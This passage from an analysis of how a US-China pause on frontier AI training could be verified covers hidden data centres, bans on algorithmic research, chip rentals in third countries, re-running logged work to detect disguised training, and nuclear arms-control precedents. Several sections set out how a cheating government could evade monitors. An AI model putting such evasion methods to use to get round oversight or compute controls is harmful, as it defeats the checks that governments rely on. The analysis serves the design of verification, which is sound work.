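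Several weak detection methods can be useful in combination. If three independent methods each had a 15 percent chance of finding a site in time, together they would have a 39 percent chance. The true figure would be lower, because a government that had planned carefully against one method would probably have planned against the others too.

### Research on a handful of chips

Finding better algorithms can take very little compute, and they let developers build the same model with fewer chips. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had taken fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s could perform that many operations in about four days at 40 percent utilisation. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of this size reliably, and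 the draft treaty would require governments to register clusters only from 16 chips upward.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. Scher points to evidence that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales, so researchers need larger experiments to know how useful an innovation is. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, researchers with eight chips could produce promising ideas but would need many more chips to confirm them.

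The draft treaty would ban research that advances frontier AI, and Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help governments check such a ban. He warns that some are not ready and that others may prove undesirable. They fall into four groups:

| Target | Mechanisms | Among the more promising | Among the more doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers and intelligence | Lie detectors, whose reliability for screening remains unproven |
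| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of their code | Signed statements from staff, which would not stop a competent cheat |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods | Allowing only approved models, which resembles the copy protection that has often failed for films and music |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do the research | Keeping existing algorithms secret, since many are small ideas that leak easily |

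Reviewing training runs is useful because it doesn't require anyone to find the secret research. Someone who discovers a better algorithm on eight chips still needs a large cluster to build a frontier model with it. If inspectors examine the code for every large run at declared sites, they can stop runs that use unfamiliar methods. The discovery would be useful only to someone with a large undeclared site, so inspectors would still need to search for hidden buildings.

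A ban would also discourage most people from doing the research. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10 percent of its earlier level, but stresses that this is speculative. If progress in training efficiency slowed in proportion, IFP's figure of a tenfold gain per year would drop to a gain of about 26 percent per year with effort at 10 percent, or about 2 percent per year with effort at 1 percent.

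Scher acknowledges that governments could use pre-publication reviews and monitoring of researchers' devices to suppress legitimate science or political opponents. Inspectors might also spread the knowledge they were supposed to contain. In the discussion of Plan A, one participant noted that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an extremely efficient algorithm and could each run it in secret.

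### When AI systems do the research

Human researchers are relatively easy to track. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so agencies could watch for experts who suddenly stop publishing or change jobs. Once AI systems can do the work, a secret programme needs few experts and therefore has fewer potential whistleblowers. If 20 people could run the programme described earlier instead of 200, each would need a 1 in 53 chance of exposing it for the overall chance of exposure to remain 32 percent.

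AI systems that do research are also easy to copy, and the smaller ones can run on consumer hardware. A hidden data centre could then run both the experiments and the AI systems that design them. If governments reached an agreement only after AI had largely automated research, an undeclared site would therefore be much more valuable to anyone cheating than it is now.

At declared sites, automation should make checking easier. Inspectors could use software to read every instruction given to an AI system doing research and everything the system wrote, a level of monitoring few people would accept for human scientists. Software could also search code for forbidden research and report only violations, without revealing trade secrets to the other country's inspectors. It would have to be hard to mislead, and inspectors would need proof that it had examined everything. Because inference takes relatively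 few chips, this monitoring would also have to cover nearly all chips.

Overall, automation probably makes a pause harder to verify. It helps inspectors mostly at declared sites, where they already have the best evidence, but verification is hardest at undeclared ones.

### Chips in third countries

A Chinese company can use a large data centre outside China, and Moonshot may have used one in Thailand for Kimi K3. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the White House's original accusation on 22 July 2026, but he did not say this outright. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that he accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) notes that he published no evidence. The companies had not responded when either article appeared.

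Kratsios also said that Moonshot had broken American export rules, but IFP and Epoch AI both say it is generally legal for Chinese companies to rent such chips abroad. The accusation may concern the servers that Moonshot allegedly acquired, but outsiders cannot tell without the evidence. The case is better evidence of a monitoring gap than of what Moonshot did.

Outsiders cannot see who is renting the chips in a third country's data centre, or for what, even though the building could be visible to satellites and belong to a well-known company with ordinary permits. A register that listed only data centres on American and Chinese soil would miss this use, so an agreement would have to cover compute that each country's companies use anywhere. The host country would then have to admit inspectors, or at least require cloud providers to identify their customers. Only two of the eight proposals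 that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include that requirement.

Kratsios made his accusation about a week after Moonshot released the model. American agencies may have known earlier, but during a pause, learning about a training run from the finished model would usually be too late.

### Stolen and copied models

IFP says that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal a model's weights and that AI companies cannot prevent it. The victim might never discover the theft, and chip counts would not reveal it. The thief could run the stolen model on chips that the pause allows for inference.

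Theft could immediately bring the follower level with the leader, though it would not advance the frontier. In Gan's model this is dangerous because any secret progress after that would put the cheater ahead. The remedy is better security at the laboratories, which each government can arrange for itself. IFP cites an estimate by RAND, a research organisation, that a highly secure data centre would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at a larger scale. That is small compared with the cost of frontier AI, so it would make sense to build such facilities before a pause.

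Distillation is slower and leaves more evidence, since the copier has to send huge numbers of questions to the original model. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built a platform for distilling American models on a large scale and had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. A pause would leave existing models in service, so distillation could continue unless the agreement restricted it. The draft treaty's separate limit on further training would cover the largest cases. The companies that serve the models are better placed than inspectors to notice smaller ones. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports a similar view from its technology editor, who advises hardening defences because nobody can stop software at the border.

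Like theft, distillation mostly helps a follower catch up, which leaves the leader less time to notice a breakout and respond.

### Whether a hidden programme could win

A secret site that is too small to find may also be too slow to matter. Gan's formula gave about 13 months for China to pass a halted American frontier if it used all its compute and learned nothing from American labs. In that model, the speed of research rises with the square root of compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which gives these rough minimum times for a programme that stays the same size:

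| Hidden H100-equivalents | Speed of research, compared with using all of China's compute | Time to pass the halted frontier | Would monitors find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 48 years | Probably not from its buildings |
| 10,000 | 7% | 15 years | Probably, unless the government concealed it well |
| 100,000 | 22% | 5 years | Probably, even with some concealment |
| 300,000 | 39% | 3 years | Very probably, if it were a single site |

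Monitors have more time to find a slow programme. In Gan's main example, deterrence requires monitors to make one finding every 31 months on average. At that rate, they would have about an 85 percent chance of discovering a five-year programme before it passed the frontier. It is unknown whether they could achieve that rate against a well-hidden site. How much of this risk to accept is ultimately a political judgement, and War on the Rocks says the same about the number of inspections in nuclear test-ban talks.

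*Introducing Plan A* reports an even more reassuring estimate, that a country hiding 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The table's figure for a similar number of chips is about three years, partly because it measures the time needed to pass a halted frontier, which is much easier than gaining a decisive advantage over a rival. Plan A also lets declared AI keep improving for years, so a secret programme would have to catch up with systems that are still advancing. The same hidden site is more dangerous in a full pause, because declared AI is no longer improving.

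A secret programme that began with stolen weights would start level with the leader, but it would still have to build a lead at the slow speeds in the table. A much more efficient algorithm would be a bigger threat. If it cut the compute needed a hundredfold, 10,000 hidden chips would do the work of a million, and the 15 years would shrink to about 18 months. A programme at a site that satellites might miss could then overtake the leader during a pause of plausible length.

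At the tenfold yearly gains that IFP reports, efficiency would improve a hundredfold in two years. If a ban cut research to a tenth of its present level, and progress slowed in proportion, the same improvement would take 20 years. Searching for hidden sites might therefore be enough to protect a pause of about a year, but a ten-year pause would also need restrictions on research, which are much harder to check.

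## Who should do the checking, and what they would see

Officials have to interpret the evidence from chip counts, satellite searches and re-run samples, and then decide what to do about it. The fourth premise is that the United States and China need a direct channel for this. "Direct" could mean that the two governments must make an agreement with each other, that each must send its own inspectors to the other's data centres, or only that their officials need a standing place to deal with each other. The evidence for these three claims differs.

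### What equipment cannot settle

A power meter can show that a data centre uses more electricity than its declared work requires, but someone still has to ask why. A standing channel gives that job to named officials with deadlines. They would also receive the chip registers, arrange inspectors' visas, and agree on how much notice inspectors must give and what equipment they may carry.

They would also have to keep the rules up to date, above all by lowering the compute limit as training becomes more efficient. Both governments would have to agree to each reduction. If each one required a new treaty, the limit would probably fall too slowly.

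The two sides should agree on the consequences of a violation before one occurs. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington usually avoids acting on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after the opponent has stopped. This is a sceptic's reading of history, but the weakness it describes is real, because a state can still gain by cheating if detection leads only to a protest. A written schedule of consequences, such as a right to resume training after an unanswered query, would make inaction harder to excuse, though it could not force a president to act.

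### Six results that do not match

Suppose that during a pause, Chinese inspectors are checking a declared American data centre that uses 100,000 H100s to serve a chatbot. A jointly run facility repeats 300 randomly chosen segments of the quarter's work, and the results of six differ from the log by more than the agreed margin. If all six were disguised training, about 2 percent of the site's work would be prohibited. At 40 percent utilisation, that would be roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days, six times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

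Baker and colleagues set out increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings like this one, starting with a request for clarification. The Chinese officials send the six segment numbers through the channel and ask for an explanation within a week, without accusing anyone.

The operator replies that its chatbot is a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each request to only some of its parts. When one part is busy, a request may go to another, so an answer can depend on the other requests in its batch. The facility had repeated the requests one at a time, so its answers could differ from the originals. Baker and colleagues list this batch effect as a known cause of mismatches, and the remedy is to repeat whole batches.

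In a focused investigation, the facility then repeats the six segments with their original batches, and all six now match. A cheating operator could have prepared this explanation in advance, so the inspectors also draw 300 new segments from the same service. If those match too, the inspectors can be about 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the service's work is wrongly recorded, provided the facility would recognise a false record. The extra work is expensive for the operator, which gives it a reason to keep better logs.

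If some segments still failed, the facility could release more information than a verdict of "match" or "no match". More people could then examine the declared code, starting with the operator's engineers and ending, in the worst case, with the Chinese inspectors. In an emergency, China could ask the operator to switch off the suspect chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for findings that nobody can resolve, since a government could otherwise commit a large violation through many small, doubtful ones.

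In this case the two governments close the query and change the rules to require operators to log whole batches. Otherwise the same false alarm would return every quarter. If the whole process took six weeks, it would use about an eighth of the 12-month response window at the start of Gan's main example, and a fifth of the shorter window at month 19.

An operator might also refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation, and that nuclear inspectors already presume that anyone who refuses is hiding one. That presumption is reasonable, but it has led to a disastrous mistake.

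### Why an innocent country might refuse

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. American leaders took this as evidence that it had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. Almost all the obstruction took place at his palaces and at the office that handled both hiding weapons and his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

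Coe and Vaynman build a general theory from this problem. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure one side that the other is complying, but not so much that the first side would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. When no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two sides cannot make a deal, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

In their model, monitoring deters a secret arms programme if (leaving out the discounting of future gains)

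[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal, which the cheat loses if monitors catch the cheating or the programme's success reveals it. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying.

Take λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1. Monitors then need at least a 22 percent chance of detection. If the gain from success doubles, they need 67 percent. Whether the inspected country can accept this depends on how much the inspections reveal about everything else:

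| Gain from successful cheating | Detection needed | Most the inspected country can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22% | 50% | Yes |
| 80 | 67% | 50% | No |
| 80, with inspections that reveal less | 67% | 80% | Yes |

The numbers are invented, but the last row illustrates a surprising result from Coe and Vaynman. If monitoring revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Protecting the inspected country's secrets can therefore matter as much as improving detection.

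Coe and Vaynman's theory also accounts for the secrets that monitoring exposes, which Gan's model leaves out. Gan includes the resources that monitoring takes, but Coe and Vaynman do not, because they consider the budget for inspections negligible next to the cost of arming. For a pause to be acceptable, both the resources needed for monitoring and the secrets it exposes would have to be acceptable.

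Coe and Vaynman draw their historical evidence from Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because its stocks had fallen dangerously low, and it feared that France would stop relying on British protection if the French found out. Because Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, the evidence shows that the trade-off can block agreements, but not how often it does. In a later book, Vaynman argues that a change of leaders or domestic unrest can create an opportunity for arms control, and that rivals who had expected deception sometimes then take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

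### What a data centre would give away

Data centres are an unusually hard case because an inspector could copy a model's weights, the most valuable thing inside, and then have the model. Inspectors can't acquire a missile this way. The training code and data would also help a rival's companies, and the layout of the cooling and power systems would help anyone planning to sabotage the site. Some of the work may be military or secret. Anthropic, for example, has run a Claude model in a Top Secret environment so that the US nuclear security agency could test the model's risks.

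China might also want to hide weakness, as Britain did. A full register would reveal how many chips China has, including smuggled ones, and Beijing may prefer that Washington not know.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Military and civilian AI look almost identical, they argue, and AI is so deeply embedded in both sectors that inspectors would see far more than they needed to. They would prefer the leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that keeps military AI recognisable, for example by requiring it to use distinct hardware.

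The similarity between military and civilian AI is much less of a problem for a pause than for a ban on AI weapons. A limit on the size of training runs applies to both chatbots and targeting systems, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to distinguish trucks from military transport. That ban would have sacrificed a great deal of civilian value, as a pause would. Inspections could still expose secrets, because inspectors would have to establish what the chips were doing.

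### Ways to show less

The most promising protection is to let inspectors learn only whether a specific claim is true. In the chatbot example, the facility needs to report only "match" or "no match" for each segment. Even 1,150 answers would reveal at most 1,150 bits, or 144 bytes, which is about the size of a short text message and too little for a rival to extract a model's weights. Baker and colleagues warn that a few kilobytes could be enough to leak algorithms or small amounts of training data, so the protection weakens whenever a disputed result leads inspectors to ask for more detail.

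It also depends on the facility releasing nothing else. Each government would have to trust equipment that the other could have tampered with. The two could vet the designs together, guard the building jointly, and compare scans of the finished chips with the published design. Baker and colleagues list that comparison among the unsolved engineering problems.

Managed access means letting inspectors in but controlling where they go and what they see. The host might cover screens, keep to an agreed route or exclude some buildings. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on such limits. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend these limits as necessary to reach any deal.

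An AI agreement could exempt military data centres for the same reason, but an exempt site would be as useful for cheating as a hidden one. A small exemption might be tolerable if the limit were near the frontier and inspectors could confirm how many chips the site held, because 1,000 H100-equivalents would take years to reach such a limit. The draft treaty's limit is lower and would leave almost no room for an exemption.

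### An international agency

The best-known alternative to direct inspection is an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In principle, this removes the trade-off between transparency and security, because the agency would see everything it needed and tell each government only whether the other was complying. It could also inspect data centres that American and Chinese companies rent in third countries.

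Coe and Vaynman argue that states hesitate to rely on such a body because they may fear that it will hide evidence of cheating or that their rival will infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. Vaynman and Volpe add that the IAEA had an easier task. Inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's military forces, while they expect that checking an AI model would require access to its algorithms and training data. Narrow yes-or-no checks are meant to avoid the need for that access, so the strength of this objection depends on whether engineers can make the checks work.

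An agency could replace American inspectors in China and Chinese inspectors in the United States, and could also receive the declarations and send the queries. But without an understanding between Washington and Beijing, it would have no mandate to enter their data centres, and each government would still decide for itself whether to keep pausing after a bad report.

### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

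Britain wants to broker a wider agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has presented the country as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes the proposed Manchester Compact, which has four parts: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute is to propose technical standards.

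The compact could give many countries common definitions, tests and reporting duties that a verification agreement could also use, but none of the compact's four parts is a pause. Burnham's principles include "independent verification of development", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, but the published outline gives no foreign inspector a right to enter a data centre. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the summit that would adopt the compact is on 27–28 November 2027, and Burnham has said that the world cannot wait that long to act.

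The compact would also need American and Chinese approval, as enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* points out, citing Politico. But in September 2026 a White House official said the US would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). All the members, including China, then endorsed non-binding American guidelines that advise against such bodies, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*.

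*The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) offers a more hopeful view. Its review of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 found no mention of competition, races or rivalry in their discussion of AI. This shows that G20 members can agree on cooperative language, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept inspections, because the documents committed nobody to them.

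A UN process would face the same difficulty. In September 2026, 22 countries at the General Assembly adopted a declaration on frontier AI safety that proposed global oversight, but the United States and Britain did not join them, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am (2026).

### Evaluators inside companies

Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators permanent places inside AI companies. They could start work without any foreign government's consent, and they would see research plans, unreleased models and safety tests that a chip inspector would not. If they published their findings, other governments would learn something about how American companies behave.

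But Beijing would have little reason to accept embedded evaluators' word that the United States had stopped, because the American government can decide who gets access. The same mitk.am report says that the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American testers had cleared them. If a close ally has to wait, China could not count on evaluators approved by Washington. Americans would be just as doubtful about evaluators approved by Beijing. Evaluators embedded in known companies also could not search for a secret government project.

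### Intelligence alone

Some arms agreements have worked without inspections. The naval treaties that the great powers signed in Washington and London between the wars limited large warships and restrained that part of the arms race until the mid-1930s. Coe and Vaynman explain that battleships took years to build and were almost impossible to hide, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor them.

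A very large data centre is the closest equivalent in AI to a battleship. Two governments could agree not to build new ones above, say, 100 megawatts and check each other by satellite. Such a limit would slow the growth in compute that shortens the response window in Gan's model. But it would not be a pause, because companies could keep training in their existing data centres and fit newer chips into them.

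Satellites cannot show what those chips are computing. Spies and intercepted messages could sometimes reveal it, and Baker and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could eventually provide meaningful evidence of compliance by themselves, though they say it is unclear how well this would work. Iraq shows the risk of relying on intelligence alone. In 2002 American analysts concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that its weapons programmes continued. They knew that Iraq was good at concealment, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them. An innocent government needs a way to correct such a mistake that does not depend on its rival's spies.

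### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose to restrain AI development through fear of sabotage. They argue that if one country came close to dominating the others with AI, or to losing control of it, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals could begin with spying and escalate to covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because, without verification, each side would continue in secret.

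Sabotage could strengthen a pause. In Gan's model, a country can respond to a breakout only by restarting its own programme, which may take too long or be too dangerous. Disabling the rival's project would be another option, but the country would still have to find the project in time. Sabotage could therefore replace part of the enforcement, but it would not reduce the need for verification.

Purely covert sabotage is also hard to recognize as punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs often fail unpredictably, which gives an attacker cover, but a government that blames a software bug has no reason to stop its own project. If it suspects an attack, it may blame the wrong country. In another chapter of the collection edited for RAND and Perry World House, Karl Mueller notes that threats of retaliation work poorly against attacks the attacker expects to keep secret. Each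 side might therefore be tempted to sabotage the other even during a pause that both were observing.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce these risks by making the escalation steps clear to both sides and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also suggest joint off-switches and AI inspectors that would read code on site and report only a verdict. Most of this would require the two governments to talk regularly. Their strategy is an alternative to relying on a treaty, but it would work better with a direct channel between them.

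Sabotage and inspection also interfere with each other. A country that expects an attack on its data centres has more to lose by showing inspectors how it powers and cools them. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that both countries should stay vulnerable on purpose, as the nuclear powers did when they limited missile defences. Neither government has agreed to do this for AI.

### What has to be bilateral

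There is a strong case for an agreement between the US and China if a pause is to outlast the American lead, because neither country would stop for that long without a commitment from the other. They could make those commitments in a treaty with many other countries. Fear of sabotage might produce some restraint without a treaty, but it would not give either side a defined limit.

The case that inspection must be bilateral is weaker. An agency that both governments trusted could inspect instead, and a rule about large buildings might not need inspectors. But no such agency exists for AI, and creating one would take time. If a pause began soon, the quickest arrangement would probably be for American and Chinese inspectors to work in each other's data centres.

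A bilateral channel would be useful under every arrangement considered here. Even if an agency did the checking, the two governments would still have to interpret its reports and decide how to respond. But the channel would be necessary only if no wider body did the same job, so the fourth premise is too strong if it means that nobody else can carry messages or check data centres. A pause does need some standing forum in which both governments take part.

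### The case against any agreement

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would decide whether Chinese companies had to obey. The paper also argues that slowing everyone down would help China because China is behind. It adds that even successful detection may be worthless, since the Allies knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing.

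The difference in enforcement is a serious problem. American journalists, courts and company staff would make a violation much harder to hide in the United States than in China, so relying on each country's own institutions would favour China. This is a good argument against an agreement without inspections. It also supports direct inspection, which would give the United States some of the access in China that Chinese observers already get from American openness. If China refused such access, Dodge and Hochberg would be right that the United States should not sign.

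Whether a slowdown would let China catch up depends on the rule. If both countries really stopped, China would stay behind. But a limit set at the current American frontier would let Chinese labs legally catch up to it, and an agreement would have to either prevent that or openly accept it.

Dodge and Hochberg are less convincing when they say that verification is almost impossible. They observe that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon with no visible change. That is a strong objection to a ban on harmful uses, but a pause restricts the training of new models. They also say that inspectors cannot check computing time, without discussing chip counts, power meters or re-run samples. (The authors disclose that Claude 4.7 largely wrote this part of the article, which they edited.)

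They would instead deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and expertise for as long as possible, citing estimates that the West's hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Their own examples of smuggling and rented chips show how leaky such controls are. Better chip tracking would make their strategy work, and it would also make a pause easier to verify. Their argument about political will is stronger, because no inspection system can help a government that prefers not to act on what it finds.

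### Whether two governments can decide for everyone

Other critics worry about who is left out. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that verification has to reach wherever the risks are, and that countries expected to follow rules should help write them. He is criticising Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies, which would exclude China, but his point about legitimacy also applies to a deal between Washington and Beijing, which could leave out nearly everyone else. He proposes a UN process on verifying frontier AI and a certifying body that no single coalition controls. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, has also called for a global compact with human oversight and auditable systems (The Telegraph India, *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*).

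Wide participation can also add years to negotiations. Ryan himself recalls that negotiators spent a decade on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. If the most powerful participant can end the talks, it makes sense to find out early what it will accept.

The United States and China could start by checking each other and publish rules under which other countries could join. They would soon need others to join, because an inspector with full access to every data centre in both countries would still have no right to enter one in Thailand.

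## What US–Soviet arms control shows

US–Soviet arms control is the best available evidence on whether an AI pause needs a verification channel. For the thirty years before 1988, the two governments restrained nuclear weapons through pledges they had not agreed how to check and treaties that each could monitor from outside the other's territory. From 1988, inspectors from each country lived beside the other's missile plants, which required much more access.

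The United States and the Soviet Union opened a crisis line 25 years before the first resident inspectors arrived. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, they agreed to link their capitals by teletype, and the hotline opened at the end of August. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear incidents. Neither arrangement let either side check what the other was doing. An incident channel can therefore work for decades without becoming a verification channel.

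### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The nearest precedent for an AI pause is the nuclear test moratorium, because it stopped both countries from testing new weapons while they kept the ones they had. In March 1958, the Soviet Union offered to stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) notes that the moratorium began seven months later, after many hurried tests. AI companies that knew a pause was coming would have the same reason to rush their training runs.

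The American, British and Soviet governments had not agreed on any verification for their moratorium on nuclear tests. According to Time's *Nuclear Tests Stop*, the Americans and British promised to stop testing for one year, provided their own monitors detected no Soviet explosions. Even so, the moratorium lasted almost three years.

The Soviet Union ended the testing moratorium openly, announcing on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing. It then carried out more than 40 tests in two months. The United States knew from intelligence that the announcement was coming, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, but Soviet preparations were already far advanced. An American intelligence estimate from that September, the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), says that work at the test sites had gone on for many months. It puts the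 decision to resume in late July and says the main motives were Soviet commanders' wish to test missile defence technology and Soviet leaders' wish to pressure the West over Berlin.

In the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), the text of a broadcast address, President Kennedy said the United States should never again offer "an uninspected moratorium". But inspections probably would not have preserved that moratorium. The Soviet tests could be detected without inspectors, and the preparations for them broke no rule because the pledge covered only testing. An AI pause would have the same gap if it banned large training runs but let each country assemble the chips, data and code for one.

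Kennedy's argument about readiness is stronger. He said the government had looked into keeping its laboratories on standby and found it impossible, because top scientists would not concentrate on an experiment that might never take place. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union did. Part of that delay was deliberate. Still, Gan's main example assumes an instant restart, and if the leader took eight months instead, it could not sustain an agreement in that example even on the first day.

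The Soviet breakout was not decisive. Kennedy said that the tests had brought substantial gains but not superiority, and that their main value was the data they provided for the next two or three years of work. Both countries already had large arsenals, so the United States could safely take time to respond.

In January 1963, Kennedy began an unverified pause in underground testing while treaty talks continued. In his announcement, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963), he refused another indefinite moratorium and said that the United States was ready to resume testing at any time. The AI Futures Project's plan for a unilateral AI pause is similar.

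### A broken promise and a kept one

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since 1975, fared much worse. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

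The United States suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention but had no good way to pursue its suspicions. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes the American government's 1984 finding that the Soviet Union had kept an offensive biological weapons programme. In 1985, the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* listed the convention among the issues Washington might raise in a commission created for missile treaties. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

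This history weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project. In the earlier example, a staff of 200 was enough to deter cheating, but the Soviet programme had at least 20,000 staff and lasted for nearly two decades. Ken Alibek, one of its former managers, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were also cheating until he toured their facilities in 1991. Inspections might have exposed the programme and removed one of the motives for it.

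But some important promises have held without verification. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries removed thousands of weapons from service without a treaty or inspections. American officials have since accused Russia of not completing some of its promised cuts, and nobody outside Russia can confirm whether they are right.

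The 1991 reductions show that large, reciprocal restraint is possible without verification. They also fit the condition for deterring cheating, because neither government had much to gain by secretly breaking its promise. Both governments wanted to get rid of these weapons, and the Soviet leadership feared losing control of them as the country fell apart. Each side also kept thousands of long-range weapons in case the other cheated. A country that secretly kept building frontier AI during a pause would expect to gain much more.

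### What sensors could see

Negotiators spent years trying to agree on inspections for a complete nuclear test ban, failed, and settled for a narrower treaty. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out how to detect tests. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But they left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when an inspection was necessary.

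Their governments then argued about these questions for more than four years. Underground tests were the main difficulty, because seismographs could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. New American data suggested, wrongly, that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic, and this strengthened the case for inspections. Washington at first wanted 20 inspections a year, though Kennedy was later willing to consider as few as five. The Soviet Union offered three, then none, then two or three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

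The gap between three and five inspections a year may have mattered less than it seemed. The American quota of 20 was meant to cover a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. If inspectors chose five of them at random, they would have a 5 percent chance of catching a single secret test. But a weapons programme needs a series of tests, and if it ran eight in a year, the chance of catching at least one would be about 34 percent. Inspectors would also improve their odds by starting with the most suspicious events. A modest quota could therefore have deterred a serious programme, even though it would probably have missed an isolated test.

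The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It required no inspections because it allowed underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions without entering the other's territory.

The American monitoring programme began before the treaty. According to Aviation Week, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a Pentagon research body, took on Project Vela in December 1959. The U.S. Space Force dates the satellite contract to November 1961 and the launch of the first pair to 16 October 1963, six days after the treaty took effect. Vela's sensors were designed to detect the light and electromagnetic signals of nuclear explosions. According to DARPA's *Vela*, the agency later oversaw a worldwide network of seismographs for detecting underground tests.

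The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty ended American and Soviet testing in the atmosphere and is still in force. But Burr and Montford point out that it made underground testing routine and so helped the arms race continue. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. An AI agreement that restricted only what satellites can see might last as long and still let as much development continue.

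### How the Standing Consultative Commission handled disputes

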